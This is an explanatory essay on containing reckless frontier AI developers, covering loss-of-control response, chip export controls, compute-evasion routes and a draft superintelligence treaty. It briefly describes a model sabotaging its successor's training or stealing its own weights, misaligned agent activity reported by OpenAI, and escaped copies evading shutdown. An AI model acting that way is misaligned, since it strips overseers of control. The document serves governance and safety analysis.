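# Preventing or responding: how to stop a reckless frontier AI developer

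## Two ways to stop a reckless AI developer

A frontier AI developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. A reckless one builds or runs systems without the safeguards their danger calls for, whether from haste, denial or indifference. The fear is that it will produce a misaligned system (one that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend) and that people will then lose control of it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight no longer adequately constraining an autonomous AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which nobody controls the system and regaining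 control is extremely costly or impossible.

Outsiders can stop a dangerous AI system before it is finished (preventive containment) or once it is running (reactive containment). To prevent one, governments might deny the developer chips, agree a treaty, use force, or threaten sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed balance in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance. Reactive containment means detecting, isolating and shutting down the system, as in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026.

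Most of the literature concerns prevention. Gruetzemacher, writing to fill the gap, splits response into two steps. Responders first cut the system off from the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots it needs to operate. They then have to remove the threat before they reconnect anything, because a dormant copy on a forgotten machine would bring the threat back.

The two approaches rely on many of the same tools. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the name "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. The term covers both the rapid shutdown of a rogue system and a moratorium lasting decades. A register of where AI chips are located would be useful for both.

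### From chips to copies

Every frontier system needs compute, the chips and processing time that a developer uses to train or run it. Few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments could therefore refuse sales, track each chip from the factory to the data centre, or as a last resort halt production, though none of these measures would affect chips already sold.

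Next, the developer trains the model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into one site and join them with very fast links, which makes the site easy to spot. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the largest site it tracked in November 2026, at New Carlisle, could supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts (MW), while the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI finds such sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. At this stage a government can forbid the training run, send inspectors or cut the electricity, and a hostile state can sabotage or bomb the site. Any of these may harm bystanders, since one data centre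 can host many unrelated computing jobs.

Once the weights are good enough to use, the company tests the system and puts it to work internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. During this period, the developer can narrow the system's permissions, monitor what it does, or switch it off. Outsiders have little beyond the reports that the law requires the company to write. Meanwhile, an employee or the system itself might copy the weights to computers outside the company.

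Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how it was released. A company that serves a model from its own machines can withdraw it in an afternoon, but one that publishes the weights cannot, because anyone who has downloaded them and has enough chips can run the model. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If that gap persists, stopping a single closed developer delays a capability by months, unless the open-weight developers stop too.

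Once copies of the system exist on hardware the developer does not control, stopping it means finding the copies, persuading or compelling the machines' owners to switch them off, and cutting networks or power where that fails.

### Why a finished system is harder to stop

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, a size that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes as a first for an open model. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Kimi-K3*, calls for 32 of its H200 chips to run one copy, and AMD describes a setup with eight of its own chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips, which are closely related to the H200, draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 32 chips need about 42 kilowatts, and New Carlisle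 has about 25,000 times that much power. Koopmanschap and Barten note that even a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks unremarkable from outside.

The compute needed to run each copy does limit how fast an escaped system could multiply, though. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that newer systems gain much of their ability by using more compute on each task while they run. If that compute rises a hundredfold, the chips that trained a model can run only a hundredth as many copies of it, and a thief who steals the weights still faces the running costs. But this limit may not last for any given level of ability. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched, at least on benchmarks, the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier.

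The other half of the contrast, that training needs a large visible site, is also weaker than it was. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer who spreads training over many small clusters, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100s, connected by ordinary 100-megabit internet. Laws and treaty proposals measure training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A 2025 treaty proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the EU's AI Act adds duties at 10^25, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. Rahman estimates that a developer could pass these thresholds undetected with hardware costing $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion respectively.

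The high end of that range is much less alarming than the low end. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the evading developer needs 4,706 clusters, or about 75,000 H100s, and slow links and limited memory make the training so inefficient that the result only matches a well-planned centralized run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would also have to buy all those chips from someone, so for the largest systems the purchase may reveal the project even when no building does. Rahman's countermeasures therefore include chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowers.

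### Dangerous before release

Stopping a half-built data centre is clearly prevention, and stopping a system loose on the internet is clearly response, but the cases in between are harder to classify. A model in internal use is unreleased and perhaps unfinished, so halting it looks like prevention to the public. But it is already running inside the company, often with access to the training infrastructure, the security controls and the code for its successor. Delaney and colleagues list what might go wrong at that stage, including a model that sabotages the training of the next one or steals its own weights. Developers also save snapshots during training, so usable weights can exist before it ends. A government that cuts the power to a training site may therefore stop the run but leave a usable model intact.

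Lawmakers have trouble with the same boundary. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. A year later, Delaney and colleagues pointed to three sets of rules that address internal use, in California, New York and the EU, though the two American laws set no minimum standard for the safety plans they require. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the rules exempt "research" and regulate "deployment" without clearly defining where one becomes the other, so a company can use a system for daily work without falling under any of the obligations.

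### Four kinds of developer

How much weight prevention has to bear depends on who is being reckless.

When a domestic firm is willing to stop, it can be enough to rely mainly on response, because the firm holds the logs, passwords and power switches and nobody has to force it to use them. But it may lack a trigger for doing so. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. The firm may also be willing to pause only if its competitors do, so prevention for this kind of developer largely means arranging for everyone to stop together.

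If a domestic firm refuses to stop, the state must get to the same switches itself. This is physically easy, but the state's authority to do it is in doubt. Barnett and Scher list among their open questions whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under what legal powers. Existing penalties are no substitute, since SB 53's fines of up to $1 million would hardly matter to a company that spends billions of dollars on chips. A hostile owner can also send the weights abroad during a legal dispute. The case for acting early is therefore strong here, but mostly for writing the law and settling the chain of command in advance, not for shutting anything down.

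A court order cannot stop a firm backed by a rival state. Other governments can try to prevent the firm from building a dangerous system by withholding chips, negotiating, threatening or attacking, but the coercive options provoke a government that can retaliate. If they respond after the system starts causing harm, they can isolate their own networks, but only the rival government can readily shut the system down. It might want to do so. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. A government that would reject any demand to stop building might still take a call warning that a system had begun to misbehave, which is a reason to set up a telephone line for such warnings, with or without a treaty.

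A hidden project has to be found before it can be stopped. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 MW, roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is so distinctive. The satellite-image classifier they rely on caught every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out if someone is hiding them, and they estimate that on the order of a million AI chips worldwide have no traceable owner. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could plausibly run 100,000 H100s under the sea if it cared about concealment and not about cost, though maintenance would be very difficult. A site in a mine would be easier to service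 and easier to build unnoticed, but perhaps easier to detect once it was finished.

A hidden site of that size would still be far behind. In Epoch AI's data, 100,000 H100s was the world record in September 2024, and the record has doubled about every seven months since. A secret project that trains its own system therefore probably lags, unless its methods are much better than everyone else's. A project that steals finished weights avoids this delay. Preventing hidden projects has to rely on controlling chips and protecting weights. If a project gets past those controls, the only option left is to respond without knowing where it is.

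### Four tests

Any way of stopping a developer can fail by starting a larger conflict, by lacking legitimacy, by not working, or by coming too late.

Escalation is the growth of a limited act, such as a cyberattack, into a wider conflict. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and low under a coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and they favour the halt. Responding also carries some of this risk. If an AI system has spread across borders, a government must either wait for its neighbours to act or act on their territory without permission.

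Legitimacy covers who authorises the act, on what evidence, and whether the people affected accept it. The earlier the action, the weaker the evidence usually is, so it matters whether force is pre-emptive, responding to an attack that is about to happen, or preventive, responding to a danger that may arise later. Preventive force is much harder to justify because the danger may never arise. Bombing a half-built data centre would be preventive. Bombing a training run a week from completion is harder to classify, because the danger may be close but nobody is planning an attack and the developer sincerely believes the system is safe. Late action also raises a problem of consent. The most drastic responses in Gruetzemacher's scheme shut down power and industrial production, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid extinction, and people on life support would have no say in the decision.

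Feasibility depends on engineering, law and politics. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only the engineering, and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may limit what is feasible before engineering does.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) states that loss of control becomes fully observable only after it has happened, when it may be too late to prevent. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Waiting for better evidence can still be reasonable, because false alarms are damaging and a government that shuts down a harmless project may not be believed the next time. But there is a limit to how long it can wait. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) states that overseers must be able to detect and intervene faster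 than the system can take any action that matters for safety. Where they cannot, the system must run slower or have its outputs held back until they catch up. A government intervening from outside with a warrant cannot build in these controls as a developer can.

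## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls have been in force longer than any other form of preventive containment, so they offer the best evidence of how well denial works. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, describes their aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes. The controls were not designed to stop reckless developers, and they apply to Chinese developers whether careful or reckless.

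### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets a performance limit and requires a licence to sell any faster chip to China. It considers some applications case by case. For others it applies a "presumption of denial", which means that it refuses unless the applicant has an exceptional argument. The licence requirement also applies to resale, so a Malaysian firm needs a licence to resell such an Nvidia chip to China. It covers chips made abroad with American technology too, so BIS can regulate chips made in Taiwan.

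BIS measures a chip's performance mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

A country that cannot buy chips may try to make them, so the controls extend up the supply chain. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US first blocked China's access to the chips, then to the software and machinery for designing and making them, and then to the components China would need to build that machinery itself.

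### Four years of loopholes

The October 2022 limit applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia slowed the links between its chips and kept selling to China. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* recounts that BIS concluded the slower-linked chips could train models almost as well as the best ones. In October 2023, BIS changed the limit so that slow links no longer exempted a chip. The next big change came in December 2024, when BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. An AI chip can work only as fast as its memory supplies it with data, so a lack of good memory limits the speed of a Chinese designer's chips even if their processors are good.

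In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set tiered licence requirements for chips worldwide and controlled exports of some models' weights. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, if the US government received a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

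The regulation that followed, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, moved chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The H200 qualifies for this review, but the B200 does not. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and resale to China from a third country still faces presumed denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

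The largest remaining gap was that a Chinese company could rent American chips in a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia and train its models over the internet. On 19 November 2026 BIS closed much of this gap. The new rule requires suppliers of advanced chips to obtain a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, and those already renting out more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers. H200 sales to China remain possible.

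### What the controls have achieved

Controls on chipmaking equipment had an early effect. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a paper from the Korean economic institute KIEP, found that China's imports of this equipment fell by 32.5%, although imports from the Netherlands rose.

Four years on, China makes its own AI chips, but not many. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and they are slower. Memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand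 outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad in September 2026 because it could not meet demand in China.

The shortage is evident even at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used the number and size of the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use. They combined this with Huawei's sales figures to infer that the site probably holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, so the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre by computing power, and less than the world's largest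 site had in September 2024.

The estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. The gap with Colossus 2 will not close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The site needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 1.3 for a real H100, though China has plenty of electricity.

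The United States has an estimated six to ten times as much compute in total as China. Export controls do not explain all of this gap. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs were short of money as well as chips. Alibaba, among the richest Chinese AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone.

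### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers use American chips as well as Huawei's. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang also insisted Nvidia had complied with the controls.

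Others had reported chip smuggling into China for years. CSIS estimated that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already there around the time of the 2023 update. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* notes that American prosecutors unsealed a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s on the day in December 2025 that Trump announced the H200 sales. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, came under investigation for renting American compute to Chinese customers, and on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put it and six other South-East Asian entities on its trade blacklist.

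*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the US with the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It estimates that the American advantage in 2027 would double from six times to twelve if the US stopped the smuggling, enforced the limits on remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. If the American total stays about the same, roughly half of the compute that Chinese firms would otherwise have in 2027 comes through smuggling, remote access and the H200 sales that the US government chose to license.

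Many proposals for better enforcement start with knowing where each chip is. Exporters could report serial numbers and buyers could account for their stock, but these records are reliable only if buyers are honest. The chip itself could instead be used to verify its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the location enough to tell, for example, a chip in Malaysia from one in northern China.

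Location checks would detect a chip that had left the country it was sold to, but not a Chinese company renting a chip that had stayed there. They would also do little about chips already sold without the feature, unless the owners agreed to update them.

### Why a large lead in chips is a short lead in models

Chinese developers are not far behind American ones, despite their trouble getting chips. Dan Wang's essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) puts the American labs' lead at six to nine months. Epoch AI's four-month gap between the best open and closed models also suggests a short lead, since the leading open models are Chinese. Still, the lead has lasted longer than RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted. It expected Chinese models to match American ones by the end of 2025, while the US kept its advantage in total compute.

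AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that what counts is the compute concentrated in one project, and that the US and China both divide their chips among many companies and uses. If China concentrated its chips better than the US, it could catch up without importing any more.

Suppose every developer's compute triples each year, which is close to the recent growth of the world's largest data centre. Suppose also that better training methods, which every developer learns, cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, so a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute is one year behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. At that ratio the lag is ln 3.5 ÷ ln 9, or 0.57 years. This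 is about seven months, close to the observed lag.

The same calculation can estimate the effect of stricter enforcement. If Rhodium's doubling of the national gap also applied to individual labs, and effective compute grew ninefold each year, it would add ln 2 ÷ ln 9 years to the American lead, or just under four months. If effective compute only tripled each year, the doubling would add between seven and eight months. These growth rates are guesses, but at any plausible rate, export controls would not permanently stop a well-funded developer.

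More efficient training also makes any fixed limit less effective over time. On the assumption above, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, a small fraction of what Horinger already has. To keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, a government would have to keep lowering the limit, and would eventually be trying to control quantities of chips that fit in an ordinary building.

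A developer can also skip much of the training by distilling a rival's model or stealing its weights. In distillation, the developer asks the rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can do this through ordinary paid accounts, and it costs far less than working everything out itself. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can make up most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying research secrets.

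Chip controls on a developer hardly affect who can run its model once the weights are published. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. So a lab that struggled to get enough chips for training could still release a dangerous open model, and others, including US companies, could supply the hardware to run it.

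Chinese developers may also become less dependent on American chips. Cottier and Bye write that Huawei's documentation indicates Horinger has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines both leaked remarks from the Chinese lab DeepSeek about Huawei's systems and the Chinese delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

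### Keeping chips and weights from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known strategy paper on the subject, proposes a narrower use of chip denial. It relies on MAIM to restrain the great powers and reserves nonproliferation for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It models nonproliferation on the control of uranium and chemical weapons ingredients.

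Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding location features to the chips' built-in software. Developers would protect their weights from theft and build in safeguards that detect and refuse dangerous requests, as companies that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the engineering as the easy part, since adding a location feature to a chip is a well-defined task. The harder problems, which are not well defined, are enforcing export controls, checking that owners really have scrapped their obsolete chips, and guarding against a company's own employees without making it impossible for them to work.

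This division of labour makes sense given the record in China. A terrorist group has no domestic chip supplier like Huawei, and would find it hard to buy tens of thousands of chips or hire people to train a frontier model. Denying it chips could keep it from training its own system for many years. But it would need only a few dozen chips to run a system someone else trained, so securing the weights matters more than limiting the number of chips. Great powers could work together on this, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have such a system.

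Security for model weights is weaker than control of chips. Parrack, citing earlier work by RAND, writes that the frontier labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state and would probably need government help. The November 2026 rule formally removed the export classification for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The classification would not have stopped theft, because thieves do not apply for export licences, but it at least marked weights as something a government might need to control. Weights are much easier to move than a rack of servers.

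### Choosing by country

BIS does not consider whether a developer is reckless, which is a basic flaw in using the controls to stop recklessness. Its licensing tests concern the chip's speed, the buyer's location and ownership, and the likely military use. A Chinese lab with excellent safeguards faces the same restrictions as one with none, so the controls give it no incentive to be careful. An American lab can buy as many chips as it can afford, even though American labs have the most capable systems and some of their systems have already misbehaved. Parrack notes that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

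The controls may also make the labs they target less careful. A lab short of compute has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one, and if it is behind, it has a strong reason to choose training. This effect is plausible but hard to check, because Chinese labs would be competing with American ones even without the controls.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress shows how China is rebuilding* describes a Chinese market shaped by American controls and by growing pressure from Beijing to use local chips. Huang and other critics argue that tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-sufficiency, and that it would be better to keep China dependent on American technology. If they are right, the controls are weakening a tool that the US may need more later, when AI systems are more dangerous. But Beijing has been trying to do without American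 chips even when Washington offers them, so selling more might just help Chinese labs in the meantime. Rhodium projects that, with strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2030 will be seventeenfold if Chinese chipmaking goes badly and fivefold if it goes well.

The controls carry some risk of escalation, but much less than sabotage or bombing. Rhodium expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep the US from committing fully to strict enforcement. The controls are most legitimate when the US refuses to sell its own products to a rival, and less so when it tells companies in Brazil or Malaysia which customers they may serve. They also have to start early, because they cannot restrict chips already sold.

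The strongest argument for the controls is that they make it safer for American developers to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says they are a major reason for the American lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called for tighter controls together with compulsory safety testing at home and a government power to block dangerous models. According to Rhodium, supporters of this approach reason that if the most advanced AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the US can accept one only if China slows down too. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

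Parrack estimates how much caution the US lead allows. On these figures, the US has nine times China's compute, and a single American lab's 3.5-fold advantage might make its research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival's at equal ability. The US could therefore use twice as much compute for research as China does, keep its lead, and put much of the rest into safety and security. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that the safety rules under serious discussion would cost American developers perhaps 1% or 2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute.

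This answers the objection that the US cannot risk being careful, but it does not show that American developers will be careful. Nothing in the export rules requires a company to use its extra months for testing, and many supporters of the controls want to use the lead to go faster. As the Huang hearing opened, Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said, "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The lead would make developers more careful only if the US adopted domestic rules of the kind Amodei proposes before the lead ran out.

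AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) adds that an American slowdown would have to come with serious efforts to secure matching restraint from China. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on training and inspections to verify those limits. Doing so would give up some of the lead that lets the US slow down without falling behind, so the inspections would have to be reliable.

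## A proposed treaty against building superintelligence

Inspections that Washington and Beijing could both rely on would require an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The draft defines it more narrowly, as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

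The treaty would stop careful developers as well as reckless ones, because its drafters think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. The United States and China would lead it, and the drafters expect most other countries to follow. The treaty would have no end date. The drafters suggest lifting the restrictions only after researchers have had years of success in AI alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend.

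### The limits on training

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so Scher and colleagues propose limiting computation instead. They would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. For existing models, they would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and nobody can recall published weights, so the treaty is meant only to prevent large improvements to those models.

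These limits are low enough to forbid training a model equal to DeepSeek-V3 by the same methods. That Chinese model, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The drafters want a safety margin because they do not know where the danger begins and expect training methods to improve.

A developer seeking permission for a training run would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for snapshots of the model during training and order a pause if they looked worrying.

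The draft also restricts hardware to stop developers from doing large training runs in secret. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, had fast links between them, or were networked to work together.

### One run checked against the limits

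Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s and wants to train a new model for 30 days. Its cluster is far above 16 chips, so it must already be in a declared facility. If the company uses 8-bit numbers and gets half the theoretical speed out of its chips, each H100 does about 10^15 operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the whole run comes to

1,000 × 10^15 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

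The treaty would ban this run, which would pass the limit on its twelfth day. If the company cut the run to five days, it would use about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP and could go ahead with both inspectors' approval. But if the company spent those five days further training an existing model, such as Kimi K3, the run would be illegal because it would reach the 10^23 FLOP limit for such training in about 28 hours.

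The inspectors could check the company's account against the power the chips drew and the data that passed between them, then rerun part of the declared work to see whether it gave the same results.

The 16-chip rule comes from the same arithmetic. At this speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a banned run on an undeclared cluster is possible but very slow. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in under three hours, though it would need nearly four months to reach 10^27.

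### Finding the chips and watching them

Owners would have to report their clusters, and the authorities would check the reports against several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. Satellites and electricity data would help them find large sites. For small ones, they would rely more on paying people to hand over their chips, whistleblowers, and police who pose as buyers or sellers.

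Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Clusters of about 16 would take until the second year. Their draft treaty gives members 120 days to find every declarable cluster and move it into a declared facility, so by this estimate many members would miss the deadline. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and sales records would list most of those chips elsewhere.

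New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Most of the leading factories are in Taiwan, which is a problem because Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a separate party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest using nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but accepts inspections through an arrangement with the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

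Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, since the treaty lets people go on running existing models. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. Requiring owners to connect their chips with slow cables would let them run models for users but not train large ones. Inspectors would also use cameras and power measurements. Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace some inspectors, but the drafters think secure devices are two to five years away. If the technical body could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

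Military and intelligence data centres would get less intrusive inspections than others. Neither the United States nor China would sign without a concession like this, but a secret training project would probably be in one of these data centres.

### Banned research

Better training methods would weaken a fixed limit on computation, just as they weaken a fixed limit on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would achieve what currently takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

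The draft treaty restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and making or designing better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. Members would interview researchers, track where they worked and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. There are precedents for such controls. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, and in the 1990s an international centre kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful work.

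Restrictions on research into new training methods are the hardest part of the treaty to verify. A nuclear weapons programme needs uranium or plutonium, but developing a new training method may take only a few people and some ordinary computers. The proposal acknowledges that such small efforts might escape notice.

### Force against members and outsiders

A member that suspected another of cheating would complain and could expect an explanation within five days. It could also ask for an inspection of the suspected site, with access within 24 hours. An Executive Council, made up at first of only the US and China, would decide whether to order the inspection and whether anyone had broken the treaty. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military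 strikes on AI hardware. A state that took such action would have to treat it as a last resort, keep it proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the threat was gone.

The council decides by consensus, so the US and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. Neither would need the council's permission to use force, because the draft lets any member with "credible evidence" act first and face a review later. Either could also veto an unfavourable finding in that review. So if one of the two cheated, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence and threats, as it would without a treaty. The treaty would still add better evidence and agreed limits on what is allowed.

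Membership matters for legitimacy because a government that joins accepts the limits and the inspectors, agrees to presume that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, and promises not to retaliate against a measured protective action. A state that disabled a member's data centre would therefore only have to prove that the run broke a rule the member had signed, not that the model would have been dangerous. That is simpler to prove and should make escalation less likely, though a government might not keep its promise if its territory were bombed.

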